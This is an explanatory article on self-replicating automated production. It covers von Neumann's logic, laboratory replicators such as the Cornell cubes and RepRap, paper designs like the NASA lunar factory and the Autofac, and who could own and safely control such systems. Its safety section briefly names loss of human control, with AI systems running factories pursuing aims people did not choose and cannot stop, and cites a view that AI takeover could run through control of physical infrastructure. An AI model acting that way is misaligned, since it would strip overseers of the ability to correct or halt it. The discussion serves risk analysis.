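# Self-replicating automated production: economic concentration and the control of safety

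## What a self-replicating production system is

A self-replicating production system is a set of machines that can together make all or nearly all of the machines in the set, as well as other goods. *Catalytic Buffering for Optimal Scheduling of Self-Replication* (2014), which treats the bacterial cell as a self-replicating factory, contrasts this kind of factory with an ordinary production line, which turns raw material into products and stays the same size. A self-replicating factory also makes its own processing units, so a full round of work leaves at least two of each where there was one.

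Engineers have worked on the idea for decades. The mathematician John von Neumann set out the logic of a self-copying machine in the 1940s. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a factory for the Moon, sketched during a NASA summer study. The factory would grow from a 100-ton "seed" of initial machines and build copies of itself, which could then do the same.

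Calling a system "self-replicating" means little without stating what it receives from outside. A robot that only pushes a fuse into a second robot, complete except for that fuse, has in a sense copied itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) repeats this example from the NASA study to show that replication becomes trivial when the system is supplied with complex ready-made parts. It is just as easy to overlook people as an input. Samuel Butler argued in his novel *Erewhon* (1872) that machines already reproduce, though only because people make them do so, and he compared people to the bees that red clover needs to set seed. A system that needs few people or none is a newer and more contentious possibility.

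### One machine or a network of factories

A self-replicating production system can be a large, distributed set of cooperating machines, none of which has to be able to copy itself. Friedman, an engineer whom Freitas and Merkle quote, thought this far more practical than the popular picture of one robot building its twin. His example was the factories of the United States, which together make useful goods and can also make more factories, since that is how the existing ones were built. But those factories have people in them, and Friedman noted that biology is the only proof that such a system can work without people.

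Some specialised equipment is also far too large to build into each robot. Making a few ounces of microchips takes several tons of machinery, a ratio that Freitas and Merkle put at about 35,000 to one by weight, but one chip plant can serve thousands of robots. Chemical processing equipment has a minimum size too. Freitas and Zachary (1981) gave about 1,000 kilograms as the smallest feasible size for the lunar design's acid plant, which would extract elements from the soil.

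Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought use the term "industrial explosion" for fast, accelerating growth of physical production once machines build more and better machines. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note they label rough, they too doubt that individual robots will copy themselves. They find it more plausible that a set of factories will do so collectively, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines.

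The single box seems less absurd at very small scale. Molecular manufacturing is a proposed form of production in which machines would place molecules or atoms under programmed control. A nanofactory would be a desktop machine that makes large objects this way. Freitas and Merkle estimate from a design that a molecular arm with about 50 parts would weigh only about 50 times as much as each part it makes, but nobody has built the arm.

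Every part in a network of machines needs a machine to make it, and that machine has parts of its own, so the list of machines might never end. According to Freitas and Zachary, whether it ends depends on how many new parts, on average, are needed to make each part. If the average is one or more, the list grows forever. If it is below one, the list converges: at 0.5 the finished system has twice as many parts as the first design, and at 0.9 it has ten times as many. Existing industry shows that a finite list is possible, but how short it can be is much less clear. Freitas and Gilbreath reported that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy". That size matters because there could be millions of owners if a system fits in a warehouse, but only a handful if it needs a continent's worth of industry.

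### What replication needs

A replicating system needs six things, whether it makes them, gathers them or buys them:

- Machines that can mine, refine, shape, assemble, inspect and repair.
- Materials that contain every chemical element in those machines, in a form the system can extract.
- Energy. Freitas and Zachary gave their lunar seed a roof of solar cells with a nominal output of 1.7 megawatts.
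- Designs for every part and every step of assembly. By the same rough estimate, a description of the seed takes 272 billion bits, or about 34 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.
- Control, which covers scheduling, fault-finding and the handling of surprises. It can come from outside: the lunar factory could run under operators on Earth.
- A site with room to grow. The lunar seed would cover a disc 120 metres across before it had made anything, and on Earth a site also comes with neighbours and regulators.

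Designs cost almost nothing to copy, and the same may be true of control if software provides it. But ore, power, land and precision machinery stay scarce no matter how many times the files are copied.

### Closure

A system's closure is the share of its parts, materials, energy and control that it can supply itself. Some engineers call the parts that it has to import "vitamins", after the substances that a body needs but cannot make. Typical examples are chips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

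A closure percentage needs a unit, such as mass, number of parts or value. A one-tonne machine that makes 95% of its own mass still needs 50 kilograms of imported parts per copy, so a million copies need 50,000 tonnes. If the machine has 2,000 parts and costs $100,000, and the imports are 300 parts costing $40,000 (these figures are invented), its closure is 95% by mass, 85% by number of parts and 60% by value.

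Measuring closure by mass makes sense for a lunar factory, where freight is the main cost. Friedman pointed out that 96% closure would cut the material shipped to the Moon by a factor of 25. On Earth, value is usually a more useful measure because it shows how much of the system's cost goes to suppliers of imports. No closure percentage shows whether the system can do without those imports, since even at 99.9% a machine that lacks one essential chip cannot finish its copy.

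Counting parts also leaves out the work of joining them. RepRap, a desktop 3D printer, makes about half its own parts. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, rated it at about a quarter of a self-replicating machine, because making parts is about half the problem and assembly is the other half. Freitas and Gilbreath list three tests for a system's production of parts: whether it can make every kind, whether it can make enough of each, and whether it can make them fast enough. A workshop that makes one gear a week can make gears, but it will delay any copy that needs 500 of them.

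The last few per cent of closure are the hardest to achieve. The NASA team compared the elements in lunar soil with several possible lists of factory materials. To reach 90% closure by mass, the factory would have to process between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of product. Full closure would take 45 kilograms for a design restricted to 18 elements, and 2,984 for one that used the 84 elements of American industry. The team concluded that importing the last 5 to 10% might well be cheaper. Its figures measure only whether the necessary elements are present and recoverable. Using machines to turn those elements into working chips is harder, so closure in finished parts would probably be lower.

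Such an import can become a chokepoint, which is an input, place or firm that production requires and few actors control.

### Doubling

The doubling time is how long the stock of machines, or their output, takes to double. One machine becomes 1,024 after ten doublings and 1,048,576 after twenty. Reaching the first million therefore takes twenty years if the doubling time is a year, or twenty months if it is a month.

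Small changes in the assumptions affect these answers a lot. Freitas and Zachary's seed takes a year to set up and then makes 100 tons of machinery a year. If each unit builds only its own copy, there are 512 units at the end of the tenth year, with a total capacity of about 51,000 tons a year. Freitas and Zachary's own ten-year figure is about a million tons a year, because they assume that all the finished machines work together on the next one and that each new machine joins in as soon as it is ready. This is the best case, with no breakdowns, queues or shortage of ground.

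Incomplete closure limits doubling. The one-tonne machine described earlier imports 50 kilograms of parts per copy. If its suppliers could ship only 1,000 tonnes of those parts a year, that would be enough for 20,000 machines. A stock that began with one machine and doubled every year would reach this limit in its sixteenth year and then grow by 20,000 machines a year. To go faster, its owners would have to raise the closure or persuade the suppliers to expand.

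Machines also wear out while making others, and industries depend on one another's output. Official input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other industry. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series by the physicist Damon Binder, combines American tables for 398 sectors with data on how much equipment each sector needs and how fast it wears out. The result is the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow with given production methods if it reinvests all its output. An economy that also feeds and houses people will grow more slowly than that unless its methods improve.

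### What AI adds

Computers took over much routine factory work long ago. Freitas and Zachary describe a line at the Ingersoll-Rand company, already running in the 1970s, on which three operators and a supervisor looked after six machine tools that could make about 500 different parts. Manual methods would have needed about 30 machines and 30 operators for the same output. Factories still need people for skilled judgement, such as tracing an unforeseen fault or redesigning a part when a material runs short. AI could supply that judgement and close the remaining gap in automated control.

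AI could also help design the system. Each machine that engineers add to fill a gap in closure may create new gaps, and the NASA team found its own procedure for dealing with them cumbersome. Plentiful AI engineering labour would suit this work, though nobody has shown that it would close every gap.

Most writers place the threshold at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects robots to proliferate once AI reaches that point. Factories also need physical labour, however, and in the Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar expect physical tasks to be automated later than cognitive ones, partly because data on physical work is expensive to gather. In their first stage, AI directs human workers, who might wear cameras and microphones and receive advice as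 they work. Robots replace those workers only later, so during the first stage the economy would still depend on human labour, which would leave the workers some bargaining power.

### Ownership and safety

Self-replicating equipment could spread productive capacity to many actors or concentrate it in a few. Freitas and Gilbreath retell a proposal by the physicist Freeman Dyson that could lead to either outcome. A developing country makes a small down payment on an "egg" machine, which matures within a few years into a complete set of basic industries. If eggs can make more eggs, capacity could spread quickly and cheaply. But the vendor's guarantee lapses if the buyer lets people into the construction area. If only one firm could make the eggs, or the chips inside them, it might impose far stricter conditions.

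An early lead could also concentrate capacity. In an economy that grows by 3% a year, a two-year lead makes the leader about 6% larger than the follower. If output doubles every year, the same lead makes it four times as large. That ratio stays constant as long as both grow at the same rate, so the lead alone does not shut the follower out. To do that, the leader would have to grow faster than the follower, take the ore and chips the follower needs, or use force while it has the advantage.

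The other question is who could keep the use of such equipment safe. The word "safe" covers four different dangers:

- An accident is harm that nobody intended, such as a design fault that every copy inherits or a mining system that spreads past its boundary.
- Misuse is deliberate, as when an owner turns general-purpose factories to making weapons for an attack.
- Arms racing happens between rivals who build faster and check less because each fears the other's lead.
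- Loss of human control means that the AI systems running the machines pursue aims that people did not choose, and that people can no longer stop them.

Davidson and Hadshar take the last two seriously. They argue that a fast industrial explosion could give the leading nation a decisive military advantage, and that many routes to an AI takeover involve AI control of new physical infrastructure. Binder said in an interview with Forethought that competition makes any agreement to hold down growth unstable.

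A safeguard against one of these dangers may do nothing about another. Dyson also imagined a self-copying solar machine for the American desert, which Congress licenses on condition that each unit can restore any site it abandons. Such a licence could prevent accidents by a law-abiding owner, but it would do little to stop an owner who means harm and nothing to stop a foreign state. Chokepoints might guard against more of these dangers, because a supplier that can charge what it likes for an essential chip can also refuse to sell it to a dangerous customer. Higher closure would weaken the supplier's power both to set prices and to refuse sales, so owners may escape oversight along with monopoly pricing.

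No complete self-replicating production system exists. Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, wrote that factories where robots build robots belong to science fiction. That is true of a factory that runs without people and makes all its own parts, but too broad if it includes factories with human staff, since the Japanese firm Fujitsu Fanuc announced a robot-making factory with 100 supervisory workers in 1980. Evidence about the machinery therefore comes from proofs, laboratory machines, engineering designs, working factories, growth calculations and physical scaling. Evidence about ownership and safety comes from history, economic theory, scenario analysis and attempts to regulate equipment that many people already own.

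## What theory and laboratory machines have shown

In the late 1940s, von Neumann showed that it is logically possible for a machine to make a complete copy of itself, including the instructions for the next copy. Engineers have since built small tabletop machines that copy themselves, though people supplied much of what went into each copy.

### Von Neumann's argument

Von Neumann had the outline of a self-copying machine by September 1948, when he gave the lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* in Pasadena. He built on the work of Alan Turing, who had shown in the 1930s that a single computing machine can do the work of any other if given a description of it. Von Neumann's machine also reads a description, but instead of writing symbols, as Turing's does, it builds another machine from the same kinds of parts as its own.

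The scheme has four pieces:

- The constructor, A, reads a description of any machine and builds that machine.
- The copier, B, duplicates any description without interpreting it.
- The controller, C, runs A and B in the right order and gives the new machine its own copy of the description.
- The description, usually pictured as a tape, lists what to build. Φ(X) stands for the description of a machine X.

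If the constructor A works alone and receives a tape containing its own description, Φ(A), it builds a second A. The second A has no tape, so it cannot build a third. Including a description of the tape on the tape itself would not solve this, because the tape would then have to contain a full account of itself, which would have to contain an account of that account, and so on without end.

Von Neumann's way out was to use one tape twice:

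1. The machine A+B+C starts with the tape Φ(A+B+C).
2. The controller has A read the tape as instructions. A builds a second A+B+C, which has no tape yet.
3. The controller has B copy the tape mark by mark. What the marks mean makes no difference at this step, just as a photocopier can duplicate a page in a language that nobody in the office reads.
4. The controller puts the copied tape into the new machine and starts it.

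There are now two complete machines, each with a tape. The tape never had to describe itself, because the copier can reproduce it without a description. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* says that the description has a decoded role, when the machine follows it as instructions, and an undecoded role, when the machine copies it, and that both are needed to escape the paradox of self-reference. Living cells do much the same with DNA, which they both translate into proteins and copy for their daughter cells. Von Neumann worked out his scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

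The scheme is relevant to production because the tape can describe extra equipment. If D is any other machine, such as a loom, then a machine A+B+C+D with the tape Φ(A+B+C+D) makes another D each time it copies itself. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the early work on self-reproducing machines, credits von Neumann with the idea that a replicator could also be a general-purpose manufacturing machine.

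Because the copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it, it also copies mistakes. If a mark changes in the part of the tape that describes the loom, the next loom will be different, and so will all its descendants. Von Neumann wanted this because he hoped that machines would evolve until they could solve very hard problems. In a factory, this is one way a design fault could reach every copy. The mathematician Edward Moore, who proposed in 1956 that engineers build self-copying machines for profit, advised against letting them evolve at all. Self-copying machines don't have to evolve, since a designer can add a step that checks each new tape against a master copy.

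### What the proof assumes away

Von Neumann's first version was a paper design for a physical machine. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) describes it as sitting in a stockroom with unlimited spare parts. It picks up a part at random, compares it with the instructions, and puts it back if it is the wrong one. When it finds the right part, it attaches it and looks for the next. Once the copy is complete, the machine loads the instructions into the copy's memory and switches it on. The chassis alone would have had an estimated 32,000 parts. Von Neumann ignored fuel and energy.

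He knew how much depends on the choice of parts. In 1949 he warned that if they are too large and capable, "you lose the problem at the moment of defining it," while if they are too small, the designer gets stuck on questions of physics and chemistry that have to be answered first. He offered no rule for finding the right size beyond common sense.

The stockroom was also hard to treat mathematically. According to Freitas and Merkle, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested that von Neumann move the problem to a "cell space", or cellular automaton, a regular grid in which each square affects only certain neighbours. In von Neumann's version, each square is in one of 29 states, and the same rule sets every square's next state from its current state and those of its neighbours. The self-copying machine is a pattern of states on this grid. It reads a row of squares that serves as the tape,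 extends an arm into an empty region, and writes a new pattern there, square by square. The new pattern stays passive until a signal starts it.

Von Neumann died in 1957 and left the design unfinished. Arthur Burks completed and edited it for *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). The machine and its tape needed roughly 200,000 squares, far more than computers of the time could handle. *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (Pesavento, 1995) described the first working version, which used slightly different rules. Making a copy takes about 63 billion steps, which would take two years at 1,000 steps a second. A modern desktop computer with a better algorithm needs a few minutes.

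This is an existence proof that a finite arrangement of simple elements, under fixed local rules, can build any passive arrangement its tape describes, including a copy of itself. A machine can therefore make something as complex as itself.

But making a part in the grid means changing the state of a square that is already there. The squares are identical, unlimited in supply and never wear out, and changing one takes no fuel. *From Idea to Reality* points out that the work did not deal with energy or self-maintenance, and that outside damage would easily break the machine. So the proof covers designs and control, but not whether a real machine could find ore, refine it and shape it accurately enough. Moore saw this at the time. He wanted a machine that would draw its materials from air, water and soil, and he expected chemical engineering to be the hardest part because von Neumann had already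 dealt with the logic.

Copying alone, without the ability to build other things, is much easier. Pesavento notes that the computer scientist Christopher Langton later showed that self-reproduction does not require a universal constructor, and Langton's patterns are far smaller than von Neumann's. A growing crystal repeats its own structure with no tape. We may therefore learn very little about production from seeing something copy itself, unless it can also make other goods.

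### Machines that put together ready-made parts

In most laboratory demonstrations, a machine builds a copy of itself from existing parts, which Jones and colleagues call self-assembly.

The British geneticist Lionel Penrose built some of the first self-replicating machines, in wood, between 1957 and 1959. His simplest model had two types of block, A and B, shaped so that they could hook together in either order, A-B or B-A. He placed loose blocks in a horizontal channel too low for them to pass over one another, and shook it. The blocks collided but never joined unless he first put in a linked pair as a seed. The seed tilted the blocks that struck it so that they could hook together, and the new pairs had the same order as the seed.

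The seed passed on only a single choice between two arrangements. Penrose had supplied the specially shaped blocks, the channel that guided them and the energy of the shaking. His later models copied chains of any length, in a way based on DNA, but they still needed finished units. In 1958 *The Montreal Gazette* raised the concern that such work might lead to a replicator that got out of control. Penrose's replicators would have stopped as soon as he stopped shaking the channel or ran out of blocks.

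In 1958 Homer Jacobson, a chemist at Brooklyn College, demonstrated self-replication with a model railway. Two types of car circulated on an oval track, and a seed "organism", made of one car of each type, sat on a siding. Its cars sensed passing cars, picked out one of each type, and switched the points to send them to the next siding, where they formed a second organism. The assembly instructions did not have to be copied, because each car of the first type already carried them. Jacobson acknowledged as a weakness that his models were "simple assemblies of complex parts", whereas living things are complex assemblies of simple parts.

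Later machines handled their parts more like a factory robot does. In 2002 Matt Moses built a manipulator from 16 types of snap-together parts. It could in principle assemble a copy of itself, but the structure was not stiff enough and it needed help to finish. In 2003 Suthakorn and colleagues demonstrated a robot that assembled a replica of itself from prefabricated subsystems in 135 seconds, with the help of three assembly stations.

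The best-known demonstration came from Cornell University. *Self-reproducing machines* (2005), by Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, working with Hod Lipson, describes a robot made of a few identical cubes that could build a copy of itself. The cubes were four inches (about 10 centimetres) wide, according to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*. Each cube was split along a diagonal plane into two halves that could swivel against each other, and electromagnets let the cubes grip and release one another. A stack of four could therefore bend like an arm, pick up a new cube and set it down. The growing copy also bent to help with its own construction.

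The process took about two and a half minutes, according to the caption of the paper's main figure, which the blog post *Robotics* (2005) reproduces. It ran without human intervention, except that people refilled two "feeding" points with new cubes. The robot also drew its power from contacts in the table, The Engineer reported. Each new cube already contained its motor, magnets and a microprocessor holding the step-by-step instructions for replication.

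The cubes did not carry out von Neumann's full scheme, because every part already contained the description before assembly began, which would have left his copier with nothing to do. The robot copied only an arrangement of four modules. That is still a real result, since the machine moved physical objects accurately enough to produce a working duplicate. But its makers had already done the hardest manufacturing when they built the cubes, and its only task was replication. Lipson argued that self-replication is a matter of degree, depending on a system's complexity and its reliance on its surroundings, which for this robot was nearly total.

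Lipson's group, by then at Columbia University, later built robots that grow by absorbing other robots (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2025, *Robot metabolism*). Each module is a tube that Columbia Engineering calls a Truss Link. 404 Media's *Pentagon Funded Experiment Develops Robots that Change by ‘Consuming’ Other Robots* describes how a tube inches along the ground by extending its shafts. Tubes that meet can connect into triangles and then tetrahedrons, and the structure moves faster as it adds pieces. According to the trade article *Robots Have Worked up an Appetite*, this counts as metabolism only if the robots do not rely on active support from any other system.

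That condition is stricter than the one the Cornell cubes met, since they relied on a powered table and feeding points. But growth of this kind is not replication, and the "food" consists of complete robotic modules that people made. The group's case for standard parts is more interesting for production. *Robot Metabolism* (preprint, 2024) argues that robots can adapt their bodies in an open-ended way only if they use a small repertoire of simple modules. The same modules could form a repair truss one month and a crane the next, so a given supply of imported parts would go further. The owners would also depend on whoever makes the modules.

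### A printer that makes some of its parts

The RepRap printer, by contrast, makes parts that people then assemble. It melts a plastic filament and lays it down in thin layers. Adrian Bowyer of Bath University started the project.

Jones and colleagues, including Bowyer, say they chose this division of labour because machines can make objects accurately all day but are bad at manipulations a small child finds easy, while people are dexterous but inaccurate. The printer would therefore make a kit of parts, and a person would assemble it in return for the other things the printer could make.

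The team also considered who would sell the parts the machine could not make. It ruled out lasers because they were expensive and a RepRap was unlikely ever to print one. It ruled out inkjet heads partly to avoid depending on their makers, who sold printers at a discount and then charged heavily for the heads, sometimes adding chips to prevent refilling. Apart from the motors and electronics, an ordinary hardware shop stocked nearly everything the first machine needed but could not print. The designs were free to copy, and the licence required anyone who published an improved version to share it on similar terms. Even the plastic could in principle be made at home, because polylactic acid, one of the materials that worked best, comes from plant starch.

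Sells (2009), in *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, used the printer to make a set of its own parts and assembled them into a working second machine, which then made one of its own parts. This is good evidence that quality did not collapse from one generation to the next, although the second machine did not produce a complete third machine.

Sells counted the parts of the second machine, excluding fasteners such as screws and nuts, and found that RepRap had made 48% of them. If the machine had as many fasteners as other parts, including them would halve the figure to 24%. The share by value was probably lower than 48%, since the printer could not make its own motors or most of its electronics.

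Sells projected that a redesign could raise the share to 67%, and that three new tool heads, for resin, conductive alloy and flexible polymer, could raise it to 94%. Even at 94%, he would have called the machine an assisted replicator. The RepRap project has claimed 70% on its website, but this can be compared with Sells's 48% only if both figures count the same things. The project expected later versions to print their own circuitry, but not the chips.

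Jones and colleagues estimated that there were about 4,500 RepRaps two and a half years after the machine's release. If the population had started from one machine, it would have doubled about twelve times, or once every two and a half months. The printed parts of the first production model came from a commercial printer, and each further machine needed a person who wanted one and suppliers who had motors in stock, so this figure is not the machine's own rate of reproduction.

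Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016) reports that hardly any RepRap owners print other printers, because a mass-produced machine based on the same designs costs much less. The writer had built RepRaps and knew the community but gives no survey, so the exact share is unknown. The explanation is plausible, since a factory buys motors in bulk and can mould a bracket in seconds, while a RepRap might take an hour to print one. Cheap printers did spread, and free designs helped, but most of the copying seems to have happened in factories.

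### The cost of simpler parts

Every machine described so far avoids von Neumann's problem of part size by starting with large, capable parts. *Mechanical Self-replication* (Lano, 2024) simulates a design whose parts are small and each do only one thing. The design has five kinds of cube-shaped block. A Simple block is inert. A Dissolvable block holds a space open and then disappears. A Mover expands in one direction at a set time, a Gluer joins blocks that touch in front of it, and a Sorter uses a ridge to distinguish block types by the grooves on their undersides.

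The construction side works rather like a cell making protein. Sorting machines separate loose blocks by type, and Recyclers load each type onto a small carrier whose shape fits one code on the instruction tape. The Decoder tests carriers against the tape. When one fits, the tape advances and the carrier releases its block, so blocks come out in the order the tape sets. The Builder then glues the blocks into sheets and the sheets into solid objects. On the copying side, a Stick-Maker prepares short rods and a Copier presses them against the original tape to reproduce its profile.

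Lano's count assumes eight block types, since the Movers and Sorters come in several varieties. The design then needs 19 machines: seven sorting machines, eight Recyclers, and one each of the Stick-Maker, Copier, Decoder and Builder. At about 120 blocks per machine, the constructor and copier need at least 2,280 blocks. He puts the tape at 72,960 blocks, or 32 for every block in the machines. But he also states that each code takes eight tape blocks, which seems to give only 18,240, so the larger figure is uncertain. Either way, the tape has at least eight times as many blocks as the machines. Pesavento's grid machine also had a tape much larger than its body, about 23 times the size.

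The minimum is also optimistic. Lano says that using fewer than 16 block types would take "some imaginative tricks." With 16 types, the same method of counting gives 35 machines and about 4,200 blocks. Sorting is slow because a randomly turned block faces the right way to be recognised only about one time in 24, so each block needs some 25 attempts on average. The machines also depend on one another, so a jam in one can stop them all.

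He simulated the machines one at a time, in a world without gravity or rotation, where glued blocks never break. He did not work out how the machines would pass material to one another or reach their positions, or how the controller would run them. He concluded that the controller is probably much more complex than von Neumann had indicated. The paper says that self-replication is "within the reach of current technology". Simulations of separate machines cannot establish that, but they do support the narrower claim that simple blocks can in principle carry out the constructor's and copier's main operations.

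Four Cornell cubes could copy their arrangement because each contained a motor and a computer. Lano's blocks contain much less, so his machine needs thousands of parts instead of four. An engineer could replace most of the tape with a memory chip, but someone would have to supply the chip. Even Lano's blocks include the Mover, a small timed actuator, and his model assumes an unlimited supply of them. Replication is logically possible, but the physical demonstrations have all depended on complex parts from outside.

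## Engineering designs for factories that copy themselves

Engineers have designed several self-replicating factories on paper, and the designs differ most in how much somebody else has to supply. The NASA study by Freitas and Gilbreath provides a scale for this, in the form of a plan to build up to a full system in four phases:

- In Phase A, a robot arm assembles a copy of itself from finished parts and gives the copy its own program. The copy then has to do the same, which the study calls the Fertility Test.
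- In Phase B, the arm also assembles useful products from a larger stock of parts.
- In Phase C, the system receives only metal ingots, bars and sheets. It has to make every part itself, including the parts of the machines that make parts.
- In Phase D, it receives only soil and ore.

The laboratory robots that copied themselves from ready-made modules belong in Phase A. The designs below aim for Phase C or D.

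### Starting from raw ground

Edward Moore wanted to go straight to Phase D. The "artificial living plant" he proposed in 1956 would stand on a seashore and take nitrogen and oxygen from the air, magnesium and chlorine from the sea, and silicon and perhaps iron from the beach. A solar battery or a steam engine would power it. Freitas and Merkle quote his argument that owners could harvest such machines for their materials, as people harvest cotton or mahogany, so a plant built mainly of magnesium would yield magnesium. Moore conceded that an ordinary automatic factory would be simpler, but if plants copied themselves once a year, as he assumed for illustration, there would be more than a billion after 30 years.

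Freitas and Gilbreath thought that plants extracting gold from seawater would soon produce so much that gold would be worth very little, so fresh water would be a better crop. They also expected that nations would need international controls to divide up the areas where the plants could grow.

Their own lunar factory is a much more detailed Phase D design, with eight subsystems. Five paving robots melt soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots dig a ring-shaped pit around the floor and carry the soil in, then dump the waste on the pit's inner edge so that the factory can expand over it. A chemical section separates the minerals and extracts the useful elements with hydrofluoric acid. A fabrication section casts parts in basalt, iron or aluminium and finishes the most precise ones with lasers. An assembly section stores the parts and builds them into machines.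 Navigation beacons, a central computer and a roof of solar cells serve the other subsystems.

The team chose a factory mass of 100 tonnes and a copying time of one year as trial values. A hundred tonnes was roughly what four Apollo missions could land on the Moon, and it fell between earlier estimates for similar factories. The team then estimated what each subsystem would weigh if the factory had to make 100 tonnes of its own machinery a year. The total was 63 to 146 tonnes, so the trial values are at least consistent with each other. The range is wide mostly because the chemical section could weigh from 15 to 76 tonnes.

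Electronics look like the weakest part of the estimate. The mass table lists 3,000 for them, apparently in kilograms, but the lower total excludes this entry. The factory could import electronics instead. The study cites earlier work that found 90 to 96% closure attainable, but for factories that would have made other goods in space rather than copies of themselves.

In the study's table, each working year takes two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stand idle through the long lunar night. The factory would therefore need ten working years, or twenty calendar years, to reach an output of about a million tonnes a year.

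Space also limits growth. If square factories build copies only on their own four sides, the ones in the middle run out of room. After about four generations, only those at the edge of the field can build more, unless the designers leave corridors for moving materials and machines. In one layout the study considers, each factory makes three copies and then stops. This gives 326 factories after nine rounds, compared with 512 if all of them had kept copying.

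In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a Phase D system for deserts on Earth. They called its robots "auxons", from the Greek for "to grow". Some auxons would dig soil, some would carry it to furnaces, and others would turn the products into solar panels and more auxons. According to Freitas and Merkle, the robots would measure 10 to 30 centimetres and run on a grid of electrified ceramic tracks, with about one robot for every ten square metres. The population would double every three to six months.

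Lackner and Wendt restricted the chemistry to the ten most common elements in desert topsoil. The colony would then process little more soil than it used, whereas full closure on the Moon could mean digging far more. *Robot, Build Thyself*, by Bass, describes how hot silicon in the auxons' process removes the oxygen from iron and magnesium and becomes quartz. Carbon then turns the quartz back into silicon, and also frees the aluminium. Some furnaces would run at up to 2,300°C, which is too expensive for ordinary industry but might suit a colony with sunlight to spare. Lackner and Wendt admitted that hydrogen was very likely to leak at 1,800°C. On Earth, the leaked hydrogen could also explode.

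Bass says the auxon system has full closure, but Freitas and Merkle are more cautious, and their reading seems right. The ten elements supply all the chemicals the process uses up, but Lackner and Wendt did not work out what the auxons, furnaces or heat sensors would be made of, or design the plant that would make the chips. They were trying to show that the idea was not impossible.

The growth claims are also imprecise. Bass writes that a colony the size of a football field, doubling every six months, could cover the continent in ten years. Ten years allows twenty doublings, which would expand an American football field to about 5,600 square kilometres, roughly the size of Delaware. Covering North America would take about 32 doublings, or 16 years at that rate. To cover it in ten years, the colony would have to double every three to four months.

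### Starting with cruder machines

A seed factory that can copy itself from the start is heavy and hard to design. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes starting with lunar machines that cannot copy themselves. The first set weighs 7.7 tonnes and has five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots and power distribution equipment.

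The first generation of machines builds a second from poor alloys. The second is cruder and about two and a half times as heavy for the same work, but it can process more material. Each later generation makes machines better than itself. Metzger and colleagues compare this to starting with the machinery of the 1700s and catching up with the present in a few decades. They think progress could be that much faster than it was on Earth because people already have the designs and can send parts that the lunar machines cannot yet make.

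Those imports are complete machines at first, then boxes of electronics, and later only the chips. The third generation makes 90% of its own electronics, presumably by mass, and the share rises to 95%, 99% and finally 100% in the sixth. If the generations are two years apart and work at full speed, the imports landed on the Moon total 41 tonnes, and the Moon ends up with about 40,000 tonnes of equipment. At half speed, the imports total only 12 tonnes, but the Moon ends up with just 156 tonnes of equipment.

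The model depends heavily on printer speed. It assumes that each printer makes 0.5 kilograms of parts an hour, while commercial printers managed between 0.10 and 0.15 kilograms. At those commercial speeds, a generation might take ten years. Adding printers helps only up to a point, because the system must also copy each one. A 300-kilogram printer that makes 0.1 kilograms an hour and runs 70% of the time needs nearly six months to make its own weight. (The paper gives about three months, which doesn't match its own figures.) Metzger and colleagues suggest printing moulds and casting the parts instead, which would be much faster.

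Cutting the assumed share of time with solar power from 70% to 40% also reduces growth more than tenfold, and assuming that robots assemble machines three times more slowly raises the landed mass to about 83 tonnes. The plan needs a growing workforce on Earth to steer the robots remotely until they can work alone. Metzger and colleagues estimate that launching enough for the 12-tonne version would cost about half a billion dollars, but this covers only the trip to low Earth orbit, not the rest of the journey, the remote operators or the development of the technology.

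### How a machinist's year becomes five weeks

The smallest of these designs is the Autofac, which Carl Feynman describes in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024). It is a metal shed about a metre on each side and weighs about 50 kilograms. It contains a small mill, a lathe, an oven, a press and other metalworking tools, plus a two-armed robot 30 centimetres tall. AI in a distant data centre runs the machine over WiFi and asks a person for help when it gets stuck.

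To copy itself, the Autofac takes in a 60-kilogram package of steel castings, electronics and other parts. It builds a second shed against its back door and fills it with tools. This is roughly Phase C, except that the package includes finished electronics. Between copies the Autofac could make metal parts to order, so Feynman expects it to pay for itself even if its owner never wants a second one.

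He estimates the copying time in four steps:

1. He takes the price of the machines in an ordinary machine shop, subtracts the cost of the steel, and treats the rest as wages. This gives about a year's work for one machinist. It should be an overestimate, because the price also covers transport, marketing and profit. One professional machinist agreed with the figure, which Feynman calls weak evidence.
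2. He shrinks everything to one-fifth of its usual length. A cutting tool that moves at the same speed as before needs only a fifth of the time to cross a part one-fifth as long. The year becomes a fifth of a year.
3. He runs the machine day and night. A week has 168 hours and a machinist works about 40 of them, so this is about four times faster and leaves a twentieth of a year.
4. He doubles the time because the robot is clumsier than a person. The result is a tenth of a year, or about five weeks.

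The second step shortens the estimate the most, since without it copying would take six months instead of five weeks. It is also the step most open to doubt, because finding a fault or deciding what to do next does not get faster when the parts are smaller. Feynman acknowledges that electric motors and the oven do not shrink well, though he thinks the effect is small. He also says he may have forgotten some machine that saves a lot of labour in a real factory, which would make the five-week estimate too short.

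At five weeks per copy, the number of Autofacs doubles about ten times a year, so one becomes about a thousand after a year and a billion after three. Feynman imagines putting them on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic, which is larger than California and has about 15,000 people. At first, outsiders would supply electricity, steel and everything else. The machines would then build windmills and a steel mill that could supply about 15,000 Autofacs from local rock. A billion machines at 3 kilowatts each would draw 3 terawatts, the output of 3,000 one-gigawatt power stations.

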